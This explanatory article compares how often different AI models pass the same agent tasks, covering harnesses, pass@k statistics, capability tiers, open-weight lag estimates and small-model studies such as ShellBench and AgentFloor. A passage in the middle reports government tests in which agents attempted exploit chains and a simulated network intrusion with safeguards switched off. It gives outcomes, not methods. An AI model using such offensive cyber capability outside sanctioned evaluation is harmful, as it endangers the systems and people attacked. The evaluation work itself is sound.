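# How pass rates differ when different AI models attempt the same agent task

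## What it means for several models to attempt the same agent task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools (such as a file reader, web browser or command line), reading the results and deciding what to do next. Researchers and companies compare models as agents by giving them the same tasks and counting how often each succeeds. The counts differ a great deal between models. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 100 everyday errands in November 2026, and average pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%.

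A model needs a harness (some papers say scaffold) to do things like open a file. The harness is the software that builds the text the model reads, runs the tool calls the model requests and determines when to stop. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, while Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are models. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A test therefore measures a configuration, which is one model in one harness with fixed settings. A run is one attempt by one configuration at one task.

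### One run, from request to grade

In one ShellBench task, the agent has to choose a restaurant where a woman named Zainab and three friends will have dinner, and write her a note about it. The agent does not book anything, although her files include a booking.

The two-sentence request asks for one place for tonight after work, a concise note, the near-misses ruled out, and the exact files behind "the decisive budget/timing call". It comes with a workspace of 180 files: emails, receipts, calendar exports, saved web pages, vouchers, and half-finished drafts.

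The harness first builds the context, which is everything the model will read before it acts. This is typically standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the request. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to list the folders. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the context, and calls the model again, and the loop repeats.

Suppose the next call opens the group chat. The messages show that Priya cannot eat shellfish, including shrimp paste, that Nathan cannot eat sesame, and that Zainab leaves Shoreditch at 6:20 and has to be back online by 8:45. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open until 22:00, but an email from that afternoon mentions a private hire, so an agent that stops at the web page will recommend a closed restaurant. The Thai place with a free table at 19:15 is the wrong branch and too far away. Cicoria costs too much once service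 is added. Kesar Kitchen has a confirmed table for four, a record of both allergies, and a voucher that keeps the bill near what the group usually pays.

The run ends when the model has written its note and makes no further tool calls, or when something cuts it short. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) sorts endings into five types: normal completion, a history too long for the model's context, output in the wrong format, an action outside the permitted set, and running out of turns or repeating itself. A model that needed five more turns fails the task, just as one that never understood the request does.

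After the run, a grader should check the state of the world rather than rely on the agent's report. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked when the database holds no reservation. For the dinner task, the grader is an LLM judge, a second language model that opens the note and checks it against nine true-or-false criteria. Four concern correctness and five concern safety, one of which forbids repeating a private family matter that appears in the files. The run passes only if it meets all nine.

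Koc and colleagues collected 531 attempts at this task. The agent chose the right venue in 522 of them, but only 152 attempts (28.6% of the total) met every criterion. Another 331 failed only the file-naming criterion, which required the note to name five records: the chat thread, the calendar entry for Zainab's travel, the receipts, the booking confirmation and the voucher list.

Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, treats this as a real shortcoming because finding information and carrying it through to the answer are different capabilities. That is partly fair, since the request did ask for the files. But it asked for the files behind the *decisive* call, and a careful human assistant might have stopped after naming three. Anthropic suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task, and here two experts might not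 both have required five. The 28.6% figure measures how often the models satisfied this rubric, not how often they can find a suitable restaurant. The harness also affected the result. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the model, eight of nine runs in Codex failed only because of file-naming, compared with one of nine in a harness called OpenClaw.

### What has to stay the same

Two models given the dinner request are attempting the same task only if everything except the model is the same, not just the wording of the request.

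- The prompt, including any standing instructions the harness adds.
- The tools: which ones the agent has, how the harness describes them, and how much of a long result they return.
- The harness and its version. Koc and colleagues list the exact release of each of their five.
- The step budget, whether it counts turns, tokens or minutes.
- Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. Vendors' levels do not line up. Most models in ShellBench offered low, medium and high, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and the two DeepSeek models offered low, high and maximum.
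- The grader. If it is an LLM judge, then the judge's model, harness and effort setting as well.
- The provider, meaning the company that serves the model, which need not be the company that trained it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, warn that services which pass requests on to several providers can serve different quantizations (copies stored at lower numerical precision) under one model name.
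- The date. The same team found that some providers swap the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, behind an unchanged address and give no notice.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) counts prompt formats, inference settings and execution context as part of what a test measures. This seems right because a failure can come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness as easily as from a weak model.

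Few published comparisons meet every condition on the list. Kapoor and colleagues checked nine well-known agent benchmarks and found only two that anyone had run with the same scaffold on four or more of the models they were interested in. Koc and colleagues built their study for this purpose, but they left DeepSeek V4.1 Flash out of the Hermes harness because they could not tie its requests to a single provider without modifying the harness, and their route for Kimi K3.1 Pro included two providers. Official guidance is still new. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations because harness design, sandbox configuration and agent reliability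 raise problems of their own.

### Counting passes

The same configuration can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so testers run each task several times. Three measures summarise the results.

Pass@1 is the share of single runs that pass. With T tasks, n runs of each, and cᵢ passes on task i:

pass@1 = (1/T) × Σ cᵢ/n

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a configuration passes at least once in k runs, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share it passes in all k runs. If a task has a fixed chance p of success on each run, and the runs are independent, then for that task:

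pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Anthropic works through the case of p = 75%, where three passes in a row happen only about 42% of the time. A tester never knows p, only that c runs out of n passed. The usual estimates therefore look at every way of picking k runs from the n, a number written C(n, k):

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model passes three of its five runs on a task, there are ten ways to pick two runs. One of the ten pairs contains only failures, so pass@2 is 0.9. Three contain only passes, so pass^2 is 0.3. Testers calculate these figures for each task before averaging them across tasks, because raising the overall pass@1 to the power k usually gives the wrong answer.

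Suppose, for example, that model A always passes two of four tasks and never passes the other two, while model B has a 50% chance of passing each of the four.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Models A and B have the same pass@1. Model B is the better choice for someone who can check the results and retry, while Model A is better for someone who has to trust each answer without checking it, as long as they use it only for the two tasks it can do.

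Real models fall in between. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its ShellBench runs. If every task had carried that same chance, it would have passed about 95% of tasks at least once in three runs and 24% of them all three times. The figures that Koc gives are 75.1% and 48.8%. So much of the failure sits in tasks the model nearly always fails, and a smaller part is luck on the day. (Some of the luck may belong to the judge, which graded each run once.)

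### Tiers and licences

People sort models into rough capability tiers. A frontier model is one of the strongest available at the time of the test, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but would not be one now. A small model can run on a single ordinary machine, which currently means it has up to about 32 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Mid-tier models fall between these two groups and include vendors' cheaper hosted models and many large models that are less capable than the frontier ones. The boundaries are imprecise, and two studies may well put the same model in different tiers.

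"Open-weight" describes how a model is licensed. The developer has released the weights, and anyone with the hardware can download and serve them. This affects cost, privacy and whether testers can know exactly which model they tested. It does not determine how capable the model is, although the same lists often include "open-weight" as a fourth tier somewhere below frontier.

The best closed models have usually led the best open ones. *AgencyBench* (2026) reports 56.5% for GPT-5.2 and 38.6% for GLM-4.6, the leading open model. But some open models outscore closed ones. On a benchmark of faults in IT systems, Artificial Analysis measured 37% for Google's Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, and 30% for Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On ShellBench, the closed GPT-6 Luna had the lowest score of any model, well below the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

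### The first comparisons

Researchers have treated "open" as a tier since at least AgentBench, in which Liu and colleagues ran 27 models through eight environments, including a command line, a database, a card game and a web shop. They scaled the scores so that the average model got 1 in each environment. Commercial models averaged 2.15 overall and open models averaged 0.51. GPT-4 scored 4.01, and the best open model, codellama-34b, scored 0.96.

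Licence was not the only cause of the gap. The team lacked the computing power to test open models above 70 billion parameters, so the open models were also fairly small. Some failures had as much to do with strict formatting rules as with reasoning. In the database environment, 53.3% of runs ended because the output broke the required format, and the rules there allowed no second try.

Those scores are now out of date. On a newer version of the benchmark that uses structured tool calls, Steel.dev's *AgentBench* leaderboard lists an open model with 3 billion parameters at 60.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 58.9%. An open model with 32 billion parameters scores 70.4% on Steel.dev's main ranking. Both open models were trained on the benchmark's own environments, so their scores are evidence of specialisation but little evidence of their general ability. They do show that open models can do such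 tasks.

The other early landmark is tau-bench, which the company Sierra launched in June 2024. The agent works in customer service, with a simulated customer, tools and a written policy to follow, and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. Its lasting contribution was pass^k, which measures whether an agent succeeds on every one of k attempts, because an airline needs an agent that handles refunds properly every time, not three times out of four. According to Sierra, frontier models now routinely exceed 80% pass@1 on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The early airline scores partly reflected faulty tasks, so *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out those whose answer keys contradicted the policy or whose instructions were ambiguous.

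Sierra has since added a harder set of tasks, in which the agent must find the relevant rules in a large collection of company documents. In March 2026, the best model passed 25.5% of these tasks on the first try and 9.3% on all four tries. Barres records that the best first-try rate was 37.4% by May.

### Four views of the differences

There are four broad views of what differences in pass rates mean. The most common is that a model's capability tier determines its pass rate, so a buyer who needs more successes should move up a tier. Others argue that small and open-weight models can already handle most of an agent's steps, and that only the remaining hard steps need a frontier model. A third view is that the harness matters as much as the model. The fourth is that each model has its own pattern of failures, which a single pass rate hides.

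The disagreement is about a few questions that tests can at least partly answer. How much of the variation in scores comes from the model, and how much from the software around it? Do models rank in the same order on different sets of tasks? Which gaps are larger than the noise in runs and grading? Do all providers serve the same model under a given name, and is a score from last spring still accurate for the model hosted today?

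## The view that a model's capability tier decides its pass rate

On this view, a stronger model will pass more of the same tasks than a weaker one, whatever the tasks or the harness. If this is right, a buyer who knows two models' tiers can predict which will do better without testing them.

Government testers already score models in a way that makes the idea exact. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, combine a model's results on many tasks into one ability score. Their method draws on item response theory, a kind of statistics that exam boards use. On the scale in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The simplest version of such a method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty:

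odds of passing = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

If a model passes a task with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p). Suppose a model passes a task half the time and so has odds of 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 and passes about 91% of the time. On a task that the weaker model passes 1% of the time, the stronger one passes about 9% of the time. If the weaker model already passes 99% of the time, the stronger one's pass rate is less than a percentage point higher.

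The same difference in strength can therefore produce a large gap in pass rates on one set of tasks and almost none on another. The formula rules out a task that weaker models regularly pass and stronger models regularly fail.

### Twelve models on the same 100 tasks

ShellBench is the best recent evidence for the view, because almost every model ran every task in every harness. Koc and colleagues started with about 10.5 million requests that people had made to personal AI assistants and agreed to share. They grouped similar requests into clusters, kept 233 of the largest 250, and wrote a short scenario for each. Developers then built workspaces and tasks around the scenarios. Two people checked each workspace, and two senior reviewers had to independently accept each finished task.

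Code tests grade ten of the 100 tasks. The other 90 have rubrics with 721 true-or-false criteria between them, 340 for correctness and 381 for safety. Grading is all-or-nothing, as in the dinner task.

The team ran the tests between 7 and 20 November 2026. Each model attempted each task three times at each of three effort levels in five harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi. With one model-harness pairing left out, that made 59 pairings of 900 runs each, or 53,100 runs in total.

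| Model | Developer | Pass@1 | Lowest and highest harness score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.5% | 55.4–65.3% | $1.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 61.9% | 60.0–65.3% | $0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 61.4% | 53.2–64.7% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 58.7% | 54.1–63.7% | $0.46 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 47.4% | 38.1–56.0% | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 47.0% | 45.1–49.3% | $0.32 |
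| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Meta | 39.7% | 37.4–42.4% | $0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 39.7% | 34.1–43.8% | $0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 37.9% | 35.9–41.9% | $0.13 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 35.4% | 30.2–39.2% | $0.36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 21.1% | 18.2–23.4% | $0.15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 18.8% | 15.1–21.3% | $0.01 |

Koc and colleagues estimated the costs by multiplying the tokens each run used by list prices on 18 November, and left out the cost of grading. Muse Wonder Full had no public price, so they used the price of Muse Wonder 1.0.

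The top three models are within 1.1 points of each other. Gemini 4 Carbon is close behind, and the next model, Muse Wonder Full, is 11 points lower.

This grouping holds in almost every setting. Astra, Fable, Sol and Gemini took the top four places in four of the five harnesses, and in the fifth, Pi, Muse Wonder Full narrowly beat Gemini. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-6 Luna took the bottom two places in all five. The top four models at their lowest effort level still beat the other eight at their highest.

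The order of the models also stays mostly the same when the grading changes. The file-naming criteria caused most of the failures on the dinner task, and they might have rewarded a habit of citing sources more than general strength. Koc and colleagues rescored the runs without those criteria and without the ones about out-of-date information. Every score rose, but the only changes in the order were that Sol passed Fable and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Sonnet.

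The sizes of the gaps are less certain. Kimi's gap with Astra shrank from 27 points to 16 under the lighter grading. All-or-nothing grading magnifies small differences because a model must meet every criterion to pass, and a typical task has seven or eight. If a model met each criterion 94% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 63% of tasks with 7.5 criteria, which is close to Astra's result. At 80% per criterion, it would pass about 19%, which is close to Luna's. This is only an illustration, since real criteria are not independent. But a model that passes a third as many tasks as another may still meet much more than a third as many criteria.

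The order at the top of the table is also less certain, because GPT-6.1 Sol both competed in the test and judged 90 of the 100 tasks. The team had also used Sol and Opus 5.5 to check that candidate tasks were fair and hard enough. A judge may favour answers that resemble its own, and the checks may have removed tasks that Sol and Opus solved easily. Either effect could reorder the top three models, which are 1.1 points apart, but neither is likely to explain the 43-point gap between Sol and Luna.

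### Vendors, prices and open weights

A model's vendor is a poor predictor of its pass rate in these results. OpenAI's models rank both first and last. Anthropic's three models span 24 points, from Fable at 61.9% to Sonnet at 37.9%.

Price does better within Anthropic's range, where Fable costs twice as much per token as Opus, and Opus twice as much as Sonnet. It fails within OpenAI's. Sol costs a fifth as much per token as Astra and passes almost as many tasks. (Sol is a slightly newer release, version 6.1, while Astra and Luna are version 6.)

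Three of the models come from Chinese developers that publish their weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came eighth, 23 points behind Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro came tenth and DeepSeek V4 Pro eleventh. A run with Kimi cost nearly twice as much as a run with Sol and was much less likely to pass.

Koc and colleagues tested large models and vendors' cheaper hosted ones, so their evidence for the tier view does not cover small open-weight models. They plan to test those later.

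### Measuring the open-weight lag in months

Many testers describe the distance between open and closed models in months rather than points. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, sets out the calculation:

1. Take the open model's score on a general index.
2. Find the first publicly available closed model that matched or beat that score.
3. Count the days between the two.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. Neither model had changed by 3 December, but the lag had grown to 93 days because Raschka now counted to that date instead of the release date. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

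Small differences in score can produce large differences in lag time because the best closed score rises in steps, one for each new leading model. Kimi and Ergo are only 14 points apart, but Kimi's score matches a model from September and Ergo's matches one from June, so their lags differ by 84 days.

Error in the scores also matters. On its capabilities index, the research group Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scores 158.2. Taken at face value, the interval means that Kimi K2.6 could be anywhere from about eight months behind the frontier to level with it. Some of the error may be common to all the models, which would make the comparison less uncertain than the interval implies.

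A model can also be only a few months behind the frontier and have a much lower pass rate. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro just three months behind, but it passed 35.4% of runs on ShellBench, while Claude Fable 5.2, the closed leader on his index, passed 61.9%. The frontier advanced a lot in those three months, and ShellBench may also test things that the index does not.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, a nonprofit that rates models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. Mozilla puts the doubling time of that length at 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. It adds that either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours. On this evidence, a model's tier matters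 most for tasks near the limit of what any model can do.

### Why the lag differs by domain

Estimates of the lag vary with what the testers measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's figures since 2025, and the cybersecurity estimate comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The government institutes have published their own, in CAISI (2026) on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

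| Tester | What they compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading open models, general index | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several domains | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models, general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, several domains | July 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | July 2026 | about 4 months |
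| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. It does not express these results in months, so the months in the table come from the models' release dates.

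Epoch AI found a longer lag for open models in cybersecurity than in general, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. Open models' strengths probably vary because each developer trains for some skills more than others. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the improvement to later training. So two models of the same size can differ considerably in strength.

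Open models also lag further on private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts them 8 to 10 months behind closed models there and 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its answers can leak into training data. Both can also raise closed models' scores, so they explain the difference only if they help open models more. The eight private benchmarks may also test different skills from the nine public ones.

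DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the pattern. It did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's own report had suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The tests covered cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning.

### Government tests of open-weight agents

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, but an agent test in July 2026 shows how large the gap can be in a single domain. UK AISI and CAISI had the model attempt two kinds of cyberattack.

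The first was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. An agent earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

The second was a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, which is about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Within a limit of 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

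These results support the tier view more clearly than a general index does, because the models rank in the same order on both tests. But the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, so the public versions would refuse more often. The simulated network had no defenders, and the institutes call the results preliminary.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. A US official has accused Moonshot AI of doing this. If those outputs mostly covered general knowledge, programming and agent work, Kimi could have picked up those skills without the ability to write exploits. This explanation is conjecture and depends on the allegation being true.

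Open models soon rose above that level. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, also found that the model could build complete exploits on its own. In October, Epoch AI found that the model could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases that did not yet include the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic had announced the first model with this kind of ability, Claude Mythos Preview, about five months before Fasano and colleagues wrote, which is roughly in line with the lag of six to seven months that Barry calculated.

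### How tier labels age

One objection to the tier view is that the level of capability each tier label refers to keeps changing. On ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol came within 1.1 points of GPT-6 Astra at about a sixth of the cost. Koc and colleagues estimate that 100 attempts with Astra would cost $91 more than 100 with Sol and produce about one extra pass.

DeepSeek's names are even more misleading. Its V4.1 Flash passed 39.7% of runs, while its V4 Pro, which sounds stronger and cost nearly three times as much per run, passed 21.1%. The gap may be due to their age, since the version numbers in their identifiers look like dates, in October for Flash and August for Pro.

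At other companies too, newer models from lower tiers have scored higher than older models from higher tiers. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, scores 156.3, while Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 152.6, while Claude Opus 4.5, from a more expensive line and less than three months older, scores 149.9. The error intervals overlap in both cases, so neither pair is strong evidence by itself. But a product name is not a lasting measure of a model's strength, and neither is the hardware it needs. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

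Supporters of the view can answer by defining a model's tier as its measured strength at a given date. The research firm SemiAnalysis similarly compares open and closed models over several years by setting the best result of each era to 100 and scoring every other model relative to it. Under such a definition, Sol belonged in the same tier as Astra in November 2026, whatever its price, and their nearly equal pass rates fit the view.

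A model's capability tier can explain its pass rate on a task only if the tier is based on other tasks. If a tester places Sol in the top tier because it passed 61.4% of ShellBench runs, the tier cannot also explain the 61.4%. The view can be tested when someone uses the models' scores on one set of tests to predict their order on another.

Even then, the score does not give the pass rate, because that depends on how hard the tasks are. According to eWeek, Z.ai reports that the same model, GLM-5.3, scored 88.2 on version 2.1 of Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 28.3 on version 3.0.

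A general score also doesn't reliably order models that are close in strength. Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all open-weight models on the general index, but on ShellBench it passed fewer runs than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at almost seven times the cost. The view is defensible only for large differences. A model well behind on a recent general index will probably pass fewer of a new set of tasks in most harnesses.

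## The view that small and open-weight models are enough for most agent steps

A model that fails a whole task may still get most of its steps right. People who hold this view therefore ask which steps need a strong model, and they expect that only a few do.

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They call a model small if it runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one person, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They argue that most of the model calls in an agent's harness are narrow and repetitive, such as choosing a tool, filling in its arguments or writing a short text to a template. The program that reads the reply needs the same format every time, so a small model trained on that format may be more dependable than a large general one. The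 agent's logs can supply the training data, and 10,000 to 100,000 examples should be enough. A model with 7 billion parameters also costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion.

Belcak and colleagues would keep large models for open-ended reasoning and conversation. They examined three open-source agents and estimated that specialised small models could take over 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, which simulates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs through the screen. They based these estimates on judgements about how the agents work, not on tests.

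*AgentRouter* (2026) gives a similar range, 55–70% of steps in business workflows. Its example is a seven-step document analysis that costs $0.42 with a large model throughout and $0.18 when a small model takes four of the steps at $0.03 each. The $0.18 total is possible only if those four easy steps were the expensive ones on the large model. If all seven had cost the same, the new total would be $0.30.

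The usual objection is that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that developers can train a small model for its one job, and that agents break complex problems into sub-tasks too simple for broad understanding to matter. But a model still has to break the problem down, which may be the hard part.

### Six levels of tool use

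*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested how difficult a task small models can complete, using 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-5. Its 30 tasks are divided into six levels of five, and each level adds one demand. The easiest tasks only require following instructions, without tools. The hardest, such as putting together a procurement bundle, require a long series of tool calls under constraints that apply throughout.

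All the tasks share eight tools, for actions such as searching a small invented database, comparing records, checking constraints and submitting a decision. The database sits in memory and there are no live services, so an outage or a changed web page cannot cause a failure. Every model gets the same system prompt. The harness counts only tool calls made in the model's built-in tool-calling format and ignores correct calls written as ordinary text.

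A run passes if the agent gives the right answer, calls the required tools in the required order, and does nothing forbidden, such as calling a tool that does not exist. Each open model attempted each task 25 times across five wordings, while GPT-5 made about nine attempts per task across three wordings. These attempts make up about 12,300 of the study's 16,542 runs, and the rest tested changes to prompts, settings and task details.

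| Level | Step limit | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, no tools | 1 | 100.0% | 80.0% | +20.0 (+8.9 to +33.3) |
| One tool call | 2 | 100.0% | 97.8% | +2.2 (0.0 to +6.7) |
| Two tools in sequence | 4 | 73.3% | 82.2% | −8.9 (−24.4 to +6.7) |
| Branching on a result | 6 | 53.3% | 51.1% | +2.2 (−13.3 to +17.8) |
| Combining conflicting sources | 8 | 40.0% | 42.2% | −2.2 (−20.0 to +15.6) |
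| Long planning | 10 | 0.0% | 10.2% | −10.2 (−18.4 to −2.0) |
| Overall | | 60.0% | 59.6% | +0.4 (−5.1 to +5.8) |

Gemma 4 26B, the best open model overall, did about as well as GPT-5. (For both models, the overall figure is about a point below the average of the six levels, which hardly affects the comparison.)

The tie depends on the mix of tasks. Gemma gained 20 points on the easiest level and lost about 10 on the hardest, so someone whose agent mostly does long planning would not see a tie.

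The result also depends heavily on one task. All nine of GPT-5's failures on the easiest level came from an incident summary task, where it used technical terms that the keyword checker did not recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee count these as real failures because smaller models passed under the same checker, but a keyword checker can reject a good summary because of its wording. Without that task, GPT-5 would lead overall by about three points.

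### What the equivalence test settles

Two models can get similar scores just because a test is too small to tell them apart. An equivalence test guards against this. The testers choose a margin in advance, here 10 points, and call the models equivalent only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. To check this, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference, which must lie entirely between −10 and +10.

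Karmakar and Chatterjee paired Gemma's runs with GPT-5's on the same tasks and wordings. Across all 270 pairs, the 90% interval for the difference between the models is −4.0 to +5.1, so they pass the test overall. They also pass it on single tool calls.

The middle three levels have only 45 pairs each. Their 95% intervals are 31 to 36 points wide, and even their 90% intervals are too wide to fit in a 20-point band. Gemma could be much worse than GPT-5 on these tasks, or noticeably better. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so the branching level would need roughly 125 pairs to show equivalence, assuming the difference stayed at 2.2 points. For two tools in sequence, where Gemma was 8.9 points behind, even a very large test might not show equivalence.

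The intervals reflect variation between wordings and repeats but not between tasks, and more runs of the same tasks would not fix this. With only five tasks per level, one odd task can move a level's score by 20 points, as the incident summary did.

GPT-5 was also the only frontier model in the comparison, and newer models have since overtaken it. The tie is therefore weak evidence that small models match the frontier models of late 2026, although small models have improved too.

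The results for individual levels are more useful than the tie. Karmakar and Chatterjee looked for the smallest model whose 95% interval was entirely above a given pass rate. For a threshold of 80%, a model with 4 billion parameters was enough for tasks without tools, and one with 3 billion was enough for single tool calls. No open model met the 80% threshold on two tools in sequence, but one with 2 billion parameters met a 70% threshold.

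On branching tasks and harder ones, neither GPT-5 nor any open model reliably reached even 60%, so handing those tasks to GPT-5 would not have made the agent reliable. On long planning, GPT-5 was measurably better than Gemma but still failed about nine runs in ten.

### Size is a poor guide to pass rates

Belcak and colleagues argue that capability matters more than parameter count. AgentFloor supports this claim, though its evidence does not always favour small models. The table shows pass rates for nine of the 16 open models, from all their standard runs.

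| Model | Parameters (billions) | One tool call | Two tools in sequence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 | 68% | 80% | 44.0% |
| Granite 4 3B | 3 | 80% | 56% | 40.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 4 | 76% | 72% | 49.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 84% | 84% | 55.2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 14 | 24% | 28% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 | 92% | 84% | 48.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 | 93% | 16% | 37.5% |
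| Gemma 4 26B | 26 | 96% | 72% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 | 96% | 72% | 48.1% |

Ministral 3 14B scored far below the 8B version, and Mistral Small's score fell from 93% with one tool call to 16% with two. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that Mistral Small's calls failed because the serving software expected a different tool-calling format, rather than because the model lacked ability. A similar mismatch could also have lowered Ministral 3 14B's score, but it cannot fully explain the gap, because the 14B model also did worse than the 8B model without any tools (49% against 75%).

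Within the Qwen3 family, overall pass rates rise from 29% at 0.6 billion parameters to 48% at 14 billion, then stay there at 32 billion. But the newer Qwen3.5 2B beats the older Qwen3 8B, so someone choosing a small model would learn more from a short test in their own harness than from its parameter count.

### The cost of a passed task

A cheap run is no bargain if it usually fails. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore divide the cost of a run by the pass rate:

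cost per passed task = cost per run / pass rate

Gemma 4 26B: $0.0013 / 0.599 = $0.0022

GPT-5: $0.020 / 0.599 = $0.033

On these figures, Gemma is 15 times cheaper. It is also faster, at 16 seconds per passed task against 41.

Gemma's cost is based on a Mac that costs $0.50 an hour and is never idle, completing 375 runs an hour at 9.6 seconds each. If the owner pays for the Mac around the clock but sends it fewer than 25 runs an hour, GPT-5 is cheaper. On a cloud processor rented at $2.50 an hour, Gemma's cost advantage shrinks, to about a third of GPT-5's cost per run. That may understate the advantage, because the
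estimate appears to be based on a cloud processor no faster than the Mac.

The formula also leaves out the work of noticing each failure and trying again. Retrying only helps if the model sometimes succeeds. Gemma never passed on long planning, so no number of cheap runs would have produced a success.

Open models can also cost more than a closed one when a provider hosts them. In *Open models as a gpt-5.4-mini replacement*, Salikhov (2026) put ten open model families into an agent built around two of OpenAI's cheaper models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano. The agent handled 100 online-shop tasks, such as checkouts, refunds and stock counts.

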